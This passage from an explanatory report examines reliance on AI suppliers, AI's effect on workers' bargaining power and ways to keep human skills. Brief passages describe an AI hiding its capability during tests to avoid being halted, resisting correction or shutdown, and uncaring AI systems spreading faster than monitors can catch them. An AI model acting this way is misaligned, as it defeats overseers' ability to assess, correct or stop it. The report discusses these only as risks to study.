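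When a supplier retires a cheap model, a customer's bill can rise even if the supplier raises no prices. According to TecAdmin, GPT-5 mini cost $0.25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sent it and $2 per million it produced. OpenAI's recommended replacement costs $1 and $5. If a bank sent the model a billion tokens a month and got back 100 million, its monthly bill would rise from $450 to $1,500. The bank could instead switch to GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, and pay $150 a month if Luna was good enough for the work.

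Many firms seem willing to move to cheaper models. Channel 24's *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів*, a Ukrainian news report, cites payment data on 70,000 American companies from the finance firm Ramp. Fable 5's share of spending on Anthropic's AI tools had levelled off at 11%. Customers were keeping it for their hardest tasks and giving routine work to cheaper models, including older ones from Anthropic and open ones from China. This is evidence against strong ties to a single model, but weaker evidence against ties to a supplier, since a customer who moves to an older Anthropic model still depends on Anthropic.

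### Interruptions in 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later. On the afternoon of 12 June, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using it or the more powerful Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complied by disabling both models for every customer, but its other models kept running. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to act.

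The US government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), Anthropic couldn't keep the model running for Americans alone because it couldn't reliably check every user's nationality in real time. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and access began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

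Suvrankar Datta, who leads a healthcare AI group at Ashoka University in India, had planned to test Fable 5 on his team's medical benchmarks. In Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5*, he said the team had dropped the plan and gone back to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. NDTV and Mint quote people whose plans changed but don't measure how much work stopped. Few businesses could have begun to rely on Fable 5 in three days, so the same order against a model that firms had used for a year might do far more damage.

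The restored service also worked differently. Anthropic had added a filter that sent some requests to Opus 4.8 instead, and warned that it might catch legitimate coding tasks. BridgeMind, a group that tests models, said Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9. According to IBTimes UK's *Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid*, nobody has independently verified that result. If it is even partly right, customers who regain access to a model may have to check its work again.

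A supplier can also decide to stop serving a customer. Cursor is a coding tool that offers models from several companies. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave 76 days' notice that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel after a change of ownership, and OpenAI said it would not provide future models in the meantime.

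The cutoff never took effect. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, then announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool, now called Grok Build, will offer OpenAI's GPT-6 models. Even under the original plan, developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the tool by paying OpenAI directly.

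Cursor had good alternatives throughout. Its chief executive said OpenAI served only 5% of Cursor's customers, and Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. Those alternatives may have strengthened SpaceX's bargaining position, but there is no way to tell whether they led OpenAI to reverse its decision. OpenAI attributed the reversal to technical progress and stronger protections for its models, and The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) notes that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

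Model retirements affect far more customers, though they come with more warning. In June 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would retire GPT-5, which was then less than a year old. After 11 December, requests for GPT-5 return an error. Google planned instead to redirect requests for two of its older models to newer ones from 1 December, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). The customer's program keeps working, but its answers, speed and cost can change. An error may be safer for a loan desk, because staff would notice it at once but might not notice that a different model had begun to rank the applications.

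Suppliers' announcements don't always make clear who will be affected. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would pause "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, along with other training and evaluation. Inference means running a trained model, so the pause could have covered customers' agents as well as OpenAI's own research. The Associated Press reported it as a pause in training, which would not have affected customers' existing services.

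Customers had about 90 minutes to prepare for the Fable 5 order, 76 days for the proposed Cursor cutoff and six months for the end of GPT-5. A bank could test and adopt another model in six months, and perhaps in 76 days. With 90 minutes' notice, it would need a second supplier already connected or analysts who could take over the work that afternoon.

### Several suppliers

A second supplier protects a firm only if the two are unlikely to fail together. Suppose each is unavailable on 2% of days. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down on 0.04% of days, or about one day every seven years. If half of each supplier's failures come from a shared cause, both will be down on about 1% of days, or nearly four days a year.

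One such cause is a government with power over both suppliers. While the restrictions on Anthropic were in force, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). An Indian firm that used both companies would have had less protection than it might expect from two separate contracts. It could still have used their older models, which may have been enough for routine work.

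Keeping two suppliers also costs money even when nothing goes wrong, because the bank has to maintain two sets of instructions and test both models after every update. It can reduce this cost by keeping its own record of corrections and a few hundred old applications with known outcomes to test any new model on. These records also make switching cheaper, which limits what the main supplier can charge.

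### Open-weight models

A developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer can stop releasing new versions, but it can't switch off the copies that people already have. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the leading models. A model four months behind may be good enough for routine work such as summarising bank statements.

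Suppose the firm in the pricing example could produce 80 with an open-weight model and would spend 15 a year on computers and maintenance. It would keep 65, the same as with supplier B. If its staff had lost their skill and B disappeared, A could charge at most 35 instead of 50. The firm would get this protection without using the open model, as long as A believed the firm could use it.

A firm that switched to an open-weight model would still need powerful computers and people who could run the model securely, and hiring them might take months. An open-weight model is therefore a better defence against a price rise than against a sudden shutdown, unless the firm already has it running.

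Politics may also rule out some of the best open models. Cursor built its own coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has since told two US House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. The committees want to ban such models from federal computer systems and from work on federal contracts. They also concluded that the United States has no open model that competes on both price and performance. If the ban became law, a federal contractor with a working copy of a Chinese model could not use it for federal work.

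### When many firms use the same suppliers

Financial supervisors also worry that many banks could lose the same service at once. In a November 2024 report on AI, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, listed reliance on a few outside suppliers among the main risks to the financial system. When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms that year, the three most commonly named suppliers of AI models accounted for 44% of all mentions. The top three cloud computing suppliers accounted for 73%.

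Those figures predate the newest models, and they count how often firms named a supplier, not how much work they gave it. The higher figure for cloud computing still matters to a bank choosing a second AI supplier, because if both suppliers run on the same company's data centres, one failure there could stop both.

A shared failure also makes other banks less useful as a fallback for customers. If only one bank's software stops, the caterer can apply for her loan at another, but if every bank on the high street uses the same supplier, she has to wait until the service returns or an analyst can read her file unaided.

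## What happens to bargaining power when AI needs people less

Like a supplier, a loan analyst can ask for more when the bank would lose more without her. On the loan desk, that loss fell from 37.5% of output to 7% as the software improved. If AI became that good at most jobs, workers in general might lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed.

### The case that people will stay needed

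Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that people keep their bargaining power as long as AI helps them do new things instead of copying what they already do. An employer will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, but demand for flights grew so much that the number of pilots rose. He argues that technology has mostly worked this way for two centuries, and that median wages have risen more than tenfold since 1820.

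He also cites research showing that 60% of people work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. To show why new work matters, he imagines the mythical inventor Daedalus automating every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to making pots. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but nothing like modern health or living standards, because those came mostly from new products.

Brynjolfsson warns of a *Turing trap*. If AI copies what people do, employers can replace them, and their incomes then depend on whoever controls the technology. A government could share out the profits, but people who no longer produced anything would be badly placed to object if it stopped. He compares this to free trade, where economists proposed that the winners should compensate the losers, but the winners gained power and went back on the deal. He thinks firms already automate too much, partly because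 the US tax system favours profits made without employees.

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep good jobs even if AI were better at everything. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that everyone should do what they are best at *relative to the other things they could do*. Suppose an hour of a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value when used for a doctor's appointment or $2,000 when used for electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment. Using the AI for the appointment would give up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so it makes sense to leave the appointment to the human.

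This works because a shortage of computing power limits AI without limiting people. If the scarce resource were energy or land, which people also need, the owners of AI could outbid them for it. Smith uses horses as a warning. They were still good at pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but the city land they occupied and the effort of caring for them had become more valuable for other uses. When he reposted the essay in 2026, Smith stressed that he had said good jobs were possible, not certain, and he supported laws to stop data centres taking too much energy and land.

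*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, argues that comparative advantage depends on simplifying assumptions that fail once AI is powerful enough. *Why I'm worried about job loss* makes the narrower objection that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks but earn a fraction of today's wages. The doctor in Smith's example still has work, but nothing in the example guarantees that it pays enough to live on.

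### How much an AI would give up for human help

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni models whether being needed would keep people as well off as they were before AI. People and a far more capable AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI need not be conscious, but it has to behave as though it pursues goals that may differ from people's. The outcome depends mainly on these quantities:

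- **Independence:** the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people. An independence of 0.9 is the same as an AI-side dependence of 10%.
- **Cost people can impose:** what the AI would lose if talks failed, as a fraction of its full output.
- **Care:** the weight the AI gives to people's welfare as against its own goal.

Suppose first that the AI doesn't care about people at all. Using all the resources, it would produce 100 with people's help and 60 without it. It would never give people more than 40% of the resources, because it would then produce less than it could alone.

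Suppose also that AI makes the resources people hold four times as productive. People then need only a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before. Any split that gives them between 25% and 40% leaves both sides better off.

More generally, exchange alone can keep people as well off as before only if

share people need < 1 − independence.

With a needed share of 0.25, independence has to stay below 0.75. (This assumes that keeping human labour and institutions going takes no more than a quarter of the resources.)

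If people can also damage the AI's output, the condition becomes

share people need < 1 − independence + cost people can impose.

At an independence of 0.9, human help is worth at most 10% of the resources to the AI. People need another 15%, so they must be able to reduce the AI's potential output by more than 15%, perhaps by shutting down data centres. At that point the AI would do better if there were no people, so only the threat of this damage keeps people above their old standard of living.

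The first condition does not depend on how capable the AI is. If the AI became ten times as capable, it would produce 1,000 with people's help and 600 without it, and would still give up at most 40% of its output in return for that help. A very capable AI that needed people to make its chips might have to offer them good terms, while a less capable one that needed nobody would not.

The threat of destroying a fixed amount of output weakens as an AI becomes more capable. Losing 15 units is a 15% loss for an AI that produces 100, but only a 1.5% loss for one that produces 1,000.

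### When the outside option gets worse

Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. Bargaining guarantees each side only its outside option, which is what it would have if talks failed. People can't count on that being the world before AI, because they might lose land, energy and materials to the AI, either in a conflict or because it outbids them.

The table applies Mohseni's model to the AI with an independence of 0.6. It assumes that keeping human labour going takes 5% of the resources. People still need 25% to be as well off as before AI.

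| If talks fail, people are | Their share with equal bargaining power | Their share if the AI has almost all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| As well off as before AI | 32% | 25% |
| Half as well off | 23% | 9% |

Bargaining power here means advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to make binding commitments. In the second row, people end up worse off than before AI, even though some split would benefit both sides. They accept because refusing would leave them even worse off.

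Deskilling can put an analyst in a similar position. Once she has lost so much skill that she can't get as good a job elsewhere as she once could, the bank can pay her less than before without losing her.

People also gain nothing from being needed if they compete to supply the same thing. Suppose a job is worth 100 to an AI, and either of two groups of workers can do it. Each group would have 20 without the job. If one asks for 60, the other can ask for 59, and they can keep undercutting each other until the price reaches 20. They could avoid this by bargaining together, as in Emerson's example of organised labour. Competition among AIs for human help would raise the price, but never above what the help is worth to the AIs.

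Mohseni also considers a small group, 5% of the population, that controls something the AI can't do without, such as computing power. In his example, this group stays better off than before AI until independence passes 0.92, even if the AI cares about nobody. For everyone else to stay better off, the AI must give their welfare a weight of 0.81 even at an independence of 0.5. The gap arises because he assumes other people have less bargaining power and lose more if talks fail. If they matched the small group on both, they would stay better off at that level of independence even if the AI didn't care about them.

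### Why the weaker side may want to stop AI development

People who expect to lose bargaining power as AI improves have a reason to halt its development while they still can. Suppose people now get 60 a year and the AI gets 100. With a more independent AI, people could get 80 and the AI 900. The AI would promise people 80 if they let development continue. But once it no longer needed them, it might offer only 30, and they might have no way to hold it to its promise. People who expect this will halt development, and both sides will miss out on the gains.

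The free-trade deal that Brynjolfsson describes failed for the same reason. A commitment that continued to bind the stronger side would solve the problem, and people are more likely to get one while they still have bargaining power.

Making an AI care a little more about people can make them more likely to halt its development. In one of Mohseni's examples, when the AI doesn't care about people, they halt development in 65% of the situations he considers, which leaves both sides worse off. That rises to 86% at a care weight of 0.8, because a more caring AI gives people a better deal now, so they have more to lose. It falls to zero once the weight reaches 0.998. These percentages depend on the range of situations he chose and are not forecasts.

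People also need to know when to halt an AI. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, even an AI that cared about them could have a reason to hide its capability during tests. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision on capability alone.

### What the model assumes

Mohseni proves what happens under certain conditions, but he assumes that more capable AI will bring them about. The conditions are that AI becomes more independent and gains bargaining power, that people lose more if talks fail, and that the losses people can impose shrink relative to AI's output. The assumption about independence matters most, and it could fail if people kept finding new tasks that AI needed them to do, or if robots could not run the computing supply chain without people.

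To work out how much an AI would have to care about people once it no longer needed them, he also assumes that its goal is insatiable, so that as it becomes more capable, extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to their value to people. When resources in human hands are four times as productive and the AI has complete independence and almost all the bargaining power, the weight it must give to people's welfare rises from 0.40 at a capability of 1 to 0.87 at 10 and 0.99 at 100. If human productivity rose in step with the AI's capability, the weight would stay at 0.40. The exact weights depend on the units chosen for each side's welfare, so the trend is more informative than the numbers.

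An AI that cares about people might also lose out to one that doesn't. Suppose caring systems give people a quarter of the resources they control, while uncaring ones keep everything. If systems that keep more resources spread faster, the uncaring ones will take over unless penalties take more than a quarter of their resources on average. Monitors who caught 40% of them and took half their resources would take an average of only 20%, which is too little to stop them. Developers could also stop the spread by retiring uncaring systems, if they could identify them.

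### If AI remains a tool

All of this still applies if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own. The stronger party is then whoever controls the AI, and "care" means how much those people care about everyone else. On the loan desk, software that does exactly what the bank wants could still leave the analysts worse off, because their treatment depends on the bank's aims.

Mohseni cites research on oil which found that states tend to be less accountable to their citizens when they depend little on taxing them. A firm or government that earned most of its income from AI might likewise have less reason to listen to its workers or citizens. Human owners may be easier to satisfy than an AI with an insatiable goal, since one person can consume only so much. But people who want power over rivals may never feel they have enough.

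### Wages after full automation

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do every kind of valuable work if they have enough computing power. People still earn wages, but nobody can earn more than it would cost to replace them. In Smith's example, the human doctor does a fifth as much as the AI in an hour, so replacing her for an hour would take a fifth of the AI's computing power. That computing power could earn $400 if used for engineering, so she can't charge more than $400 an hour, however rich her patients become.

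Restrepo and Smith disagree about what happens to that limit. Smith expects computing power to become ever more valuable as the economy grows, which would let her charge more. In Restrepo's model, the value of each unit of computing power settles at a fixed level, so wages stop rising while the economy keeps growing.

Suppose it would take 100 units of computing power to replace all human work. In the simplest version of the model, where computers do some of every kind of work, workers' share of income changes as follows:

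| Computing power in the economy | Value of human work, in units of computing power | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 100 | 1% |

The last column also shows how much the AI side depends on people. A general strike would cut total output by half in the first row and by 1% in the last, though wages are the same in both.

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn more than they did before AI could do their jobs. If they didn't, some of them could set up a separate economy without AI and produce what they used to. But if they needed land or energy to do that, they would have to compete with AI for it, and the argument could fail. Restrepo thinks AI would ease this problem by expanding the supply of such resources.

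Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, are less confident that workers would benefit. Today's workers already use much automation, so a comparison with an economy that has none doesn't show whether further automation will help them. Restrepo also assumes that workers are paid the value of what they add. Thompson and colleagues point out that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to change that.

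Wages could also rise for years before falling. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes a race between automation and the build-up of capital, such as machines. If automation is slow enough, people always have enough work and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to the complexity of tasks people can do, and machines reach it, wages collapse. They may fall earlier if automation outpaces investment, and shortages of resources in fixed supply could deepen the fall.

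Workers' bargaining power could fall suddenly when software becomes able to do the last task that needed people. Suppose a bank needs a document check for each loan, which software does almost for free, and an interview, which only people can do. An interviewer who handles 20 loans a week, each worth $100 to the bank, adds $2,000 a week. If software can later do the interviews for $5 a loan, the bank has no reason to pay her more than $100 a week. Her bargaining position was strongest just before that change, so a high wage would have been weak evidence that her job was secure.

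### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to governments and culture as well as the economy. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need their work. The paper argues that the second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

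In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy and workers receive about 60% of its income. Firms therefore have to make things people want, and people earn the money to buy them by working. If AI did most of the work, even without seeking power, firms would depend less on people as workers and customers. A state that then taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to represent its citizens, and firms that had grown rich from AI could lobby against laws that protected human jobs.

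Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may keep getting richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become permanent and might lead to human extinction.

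Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice, because output and living standards could rise at the same time. Workers' share of income might be a better warning sign, but economists disagree about its past trend. Kulveit and colleagues describe the American share as stable for over a century, while Brynjolfsson cites evidence that it has been declining.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. AI developers currently need chip factories, power stations, investors and paying customers, so if lost wages caused a deep slump or political unrest, AI development might slow too, which would give people time to respond.

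Thompson and colleagues give another reason to expect a slow transition. They cite a 2024 study that estimated that, for tasks computer vision could already do, employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. The study covered only computer vision, so it is weak evidence about office work that a language model can do cheaply. High costs would also only delay the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

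### Reasons the outcome could be better

People may still want some things only from other people. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where human struggle is much of what spectators pay to see. If enough work of this kind remained, AI would never become fully independent of people. But in Mohseni's model, the work must be worth more than the resources people need, and the people who do it must be hard to replace. A famous athlete is harder to replace than a waiter whose customers want a human but don't mind which one.

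If abundance made the resources people hold 100 times as productive, people would need only 1% of them to be as well off as before. Exchange could then be enough to support them until independence reached 0.99, as long as sustaining human labour took no more than that 1%. Mohseni accepts that growth helps in this way, but an AI that neither needed people nor cared about them would have no reason to leave them even 1%. People also need some land, food and energy, however good technology becomes.

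Laws could protect people who have little bargaining power. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that people and AI systems both gain from repeated trade. Mohseni replies that this works only while people have something worth trading. Other laws might last longer, but their effect depends on how the enforcers treat everyone else. Protection doesn't always require economic usefulness, since many countries support people who are too old or ill to work. But those people live among workers who vote and who may expect to need the same help one day.

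Matthew Barnett argued in his 2024 essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni partly agrees. If the AI can get what it wants without taking anything from people, they lose nothing when bargaining fails. But people are in danger if it wants the same land or energy they do. When people replaced their horses with tractors, the number of horses fell sharply, even though people had nothing against them.

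People may also want to be able to correct an AI or switch it off, and an AI could leave their land and food alone without allowing either. In Mohseni's model, the more likely people are to correct the AI, the more it must care about them to allow correction.

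## Ways to keep people able to work without AI

A bank can't keep its loan analysts in practice at everything the software now does, and it has little reason to try. Practising how to format a letter wastes time if anyone could relearn it in an hour. Practice at reading accounts is worth keeping up, because an analyst who can't read them can't tell when the software has misread them.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues use the term *governable dependence* for dependence that an organisation can observe, that suits each person's role, and that leaves people with the abilities they still need. Under this definition, an analyst at a bank could rely heavily on AI for some tasks. The definition doesn't specify which abilities she needs, so the bank has to decide that first.

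### Choosing which skills to keep

Two analysts who score the same on a test without AI can differ greatly in how much they add to the AI's work. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) illustrates this with 25 equally common types of case, of which the AI always gets 20 right and 5 wrong. A trainee can at first handle 10 of the types the AI gets right and one of the types it gets wrong. She then learns either by working from the AI's answers or by attempting each case herself first, and training stops when she can handle 17 types, or 68% of cases.

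| | Learned from the AI's answers | Attempted cases herself |
|---|---|---|
| Types that she and the AI both get right | 16 | 14.3 on average |
| Types that only she gets right | 1 | 2.7 on average |
| Unaided accuracy | 68% | 68% |
| Accuracy with the AI | 84% | 91% |
| The same, less the cost of her effort | 78% | 85% |

The AI alone scores 80%. Once the bank counts the effort involved, it gains from having the second trainee work through cases independently, but would do better without the first trainee's help.

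This model uses invented numbers, and its assumptions favour independent work in two ways. A trainee who follows the AI learns nothing about the cases it gets wrong, and when she and the AI disagree, they always settle on the right answer. If both kinds of training taught her equally well about the AI's failures, the difference would disappear.

There is some evidence that people and AI can have similar scores but make different mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of three people got 62.5% of judgements about AI safety right, and an AI model got 65.3%. Someone who always knew which answer to believe would have scored more than ten percentage points higher than either, but the methods the researchers tried for choosing between the answers added little. The mistakes of two AI models from different companies were more alike than those of a person and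 a model, so a second model may be a poor substitute for a human checker.

People can also learn the AI's mistakes. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe a study in which medical trainees who had received AI advice repeated its systematic error when they later worked alone.

Where an AI's errors could do serious harm, a usable rule is to keep the skills people need to notice those errors, correct them or do the work without the AI. On the loan desk, everyone who signs approvals should be able to notice a misleading summary, because otherwise the legal power to override the software is of little use. A few senior analysts may be enough to correct its decisions on unusual businesses. During an outage, the bank needs enough practised analysts to handle urgent applications, but not enough to handle all 84 a week.

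### Working without AI at set intervals

The simplest way to keep a skill is to use it regularly. In Park and colleagues' simulations with an AI capability of 0.9, doing 20% of tasks without AI, or one day in five, left people with 92% more skill than they would otherwise have had. But if that increase is measured from the average skill of 0.16 in the main simulation, people who started at about 0.8 still fell to about 0.31.

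The amount of practice needed depends on how fast the skill fades. In the fixed-delegation version of Huang and Vishnoi's model, someone who delegates 80% of her work ends up with a skill of 0.11 if the decay strength is 2, but 0.5 if it is 0.25. Nobody has measured the decay strength for loan analysts, so the bank would have to choose a practice schedule and test whether it works.

The output lost to practising without AI can be estimated. An analyst who handles 84 applications a week with the software and 60 without it would complete about five fewer a week, or 6%, if she worked unaided one day in five. If her unaided output had already fallen to 48 a week, she would complete about seven fewer. Practice therefore reduces output less if it starts before the skill has faded.

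Few firms seem to have a schedule of any kind. According to The News' *Is AI deskilling you?*, Boston Consulting Group surveyed more than 70 senior executives in June 2026, and half said that critical skills were eroding in their organisations. Only one firm in ten had a plan for this, and one in three had never discussed it. These figures come from a consultancy's small survey of executives' impressions, not from tests of skill.

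David Martin of Boston Consulting Group recommends a week without AI every quarter. That would reduce the loan desk's output by only about 2%, but people would go about 12 weeks between these weeks. The exercise may work better as a test of whether people can still do the job than as a way to keep them in practice.

### Manual flying

Aviation offers the longest precedent. In 1996, a team at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, reported weaknesses in how crews managed automated flight systems. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA tells airlines that every pilot should be fully able to fly the aircraft by hand. It also recommends that airlines find suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights, so that pilots stay proficient.

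This guidance isn't binding, though American rules require airlines to train pilots in the subjects it covers. The FAA also recommends that airlines regularly review their policies using data from training and flights. A bank could copy that approach by choosing low-risk files for staff to handle without AI and adjusting the number in response to test results.

Studies of pilots suggest that some skills need more practice than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. According to Werfelman's summary in *Use It or Lose It* (2015), the pilots were still good at scanning instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

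Sixteen pilots is a small group, and pilots don't always retain their hand-flying skills so well. In another test, a significant proportion of pilots of highly automated aircraft did poorly on a difficult manual task, and recent practice affected their performance more than long experience did.

Inside Science reports that Casner's team recommended extra practice on flights or in simulators, and that some airlines encourage pilots to switch off the automation occasionally. If office work is similar, analysts should use their time without AI to work out what a set of accounts means, since they are less likely to forget how to fill in the forms.

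### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An analyst can also practise without giving up the AI, by recording her own decision before she sees its recommendation. She then has to read the file and form a view rather than adjust the AI's answer. Hiding the recommendation after she has seen it wouldn't have the same effect, because she would already have it in mind.

Evidence from learning and office work is encouraging. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which students who had to come up with ideas before consulting a language model did no better at first but made the largest gains on a later task without AI. In another experiment it cites, people who had enough time and started work without AI retained more of the material and produced better work overall.

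The analyst also needs to find out whether she was right. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed a diagnostic-training study in which some people got feedback on each case and others got only the AI's advice. When they later worked without AI, the feedback group was about 8 percentage points more accurate (95% range 0.5 to 15) on cases that depended on a rule nobody had told them. However, that group may have become more inclined to give one particular answer rather than better at diagnosis.

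Loan analysts may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, so a bank could have them practise on old applications whose outcomes it already knows. It could also have them decide on live applications before seeing the software's recommendation. Doing this for every application would use up much of the time the software saves, so the bank might require it only for a random sample and for decisions where a mistake would cost the most.

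### Giving beginners access in stages

Delaying access to AI could protect beginners in Huang and Vishnoi's model. The analyst who started with a skill of 0.4 became dependent after delegating 30% of her files to an AI with a skill of 0.5. Practising alone, she would have reached 0.5 in about 0.74 units of time. If the bank had withheld the AI until then, she could have delegated the same 30% and still reached full skill, because the boundary at that point is 33%.

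Waiting does more harm as the AI improves. If its skill were 0.8, she would need about 5.1 units of time to catch up, and she could then safely delegate only 11% of her work. The bank would have to accept worse results from her for about seven times as long.

A bank could set a test for each task instead of a fixed waiting period. A junior analyst might use AI for letters from her first day but summarise bank statements herself until she could reliably spot a seasonal business. The study of patent lawyers described earlier gives some support for this, since only the senior lawyers worked better alone after using AI. But that study didn't compare early access with delayed access, which a bank would need to know.

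### Tools that make people think first

The best evidence for hints came from the guarded tutor described earlier, but its advantage over the unrestricted tutor now looks less certain. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data with methods suited to the small number of classes (44). Students who got hints scored about 5 percentage points higher in the exam than those with the unrestricted tutor, but the 95% range runs from 2 points lower to 12 points higher.

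Kewenig and colleagues at Microsoft tested a tool for office work that prompted people to think before the AI wrote anything. They had 297 American workers each write two professional briefs with GPT-5.3, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on introducing hybrid work. For the first brief, about half the workers had a *metacognitive scaffold*, a set of panels for planning. These workers filled in what they wanted to say, who would read it and what they wanted the reader to do, then chose how to break up the task. Everyone wrote the second brief with the AI but without the panels.

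| | Had the panels for the first brief | Never had the panels |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Mental load during first brief (1–10) | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Time on second brief | 10.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Quality of instructions to the AI, second brief (0–39) | 14.4 | 11.1 |
| Recalled first topic three days later | 65% | 46% |
| Recalled second topic three days later | 54% | 38% |

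The panels improved the first brief by 0.09 points on a four-point scale, as scored by an AI model, and the group that had used them was still 0.07 points ahead on the second. Human raters found larger differences, of 0.44 and 0.43 points, in a sample of 107 briefs, but those estimates are less precise. Both groups spent about the same time on the second brief, so the people who had used the panels seem to have learned to give the AI better instructions.

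This is useful, but it doesn't show that participants became better at writing without AI. The recall results are also uncertain, because only 159 people returned for the follow-up, which asked them only to name their topics. Although a top-ranked brief could earn a £20 bonus, 37% of those who had used the panels and 44% of the others gave the AI the task wording almost unchanged.

People who had the panels rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. A supplier that relied on satisfaction scores might therefore remove a feature that was helping its users.

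Tools can also teach by example. Kewenig and colleagues cite an experiment in which people practised writing with an AI tool that showed them high-quality examples. They put in less effort during practice but later wrote better cover letters on their own than people who had received feedback from human editors.

### Changing how quickly people hand over work

A bank could also slow the rate at which people hand over more work after the AI does well. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, this gives people who are less skilled than the AI time to catch up. The analyst who became dependent started with a skill of 0.4 and delegated 30% of her work to an AI with a skill of 0.5. In the model, she reaches full skill instead if she adjusts her delegation at a tenth of the speed.

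Someone who is already better than the AI should instead take work back quickly. Huang and Vishnoi therefore simulate a person who responds twice as strongly when the AI does worse than she does as when it does better. In this simulation, more starting points lead to full skill. The stronger response can't help a beginner, because it begins only once she does better than the AI.

The bank might raise the software's share of files by no more than a few percentage points a quarter, but cut it immediately after a bad month. It would need to track how well both the analysts and the software perform, because a limit that protects a beginner could stop an expert from taking work back.

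Huang and Vishnoi also consider making delegation less attractive, for example by adding an extra step or rewarding practice. Suppose an AI has a skill of 0.8, so its average loss is 0.04. If using it felt like an additional loss of 0.21, the analyst would treat it like an AI with a skill of 0.5. Starting at 0.4 and delegating 20%, she would then reach full skill instead of becoming dependent, as in the earlier comparison of the two AIs. While she was learning, the bank would get worse work from her than the AI could have produced. Nobody has tested these rules on real workers.

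### Switching the AI off as a drill

A drill in working without AI tests the whole organisation as well as people's skills. Analysts may still know how to assess a loan but find that they can't get the original records or that only the software can update the customer's file. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives problems like these as a reason an organisation might have the legal authority and technical ability to stop an AI but still be unable to do without it. Separate backup systems, experienced staff and a tested procedure for switching over would make stopping the AI less disruptive.

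The bank could begin with an announced drill on one team, then try one without notice. It should let the team turn the software back on if urgent applications start to pile up. A team that handled 12 applications in a day without the software, instead of about 17, would fall about five behind, a small setback compared with discovering the same problem during a real shutdown.

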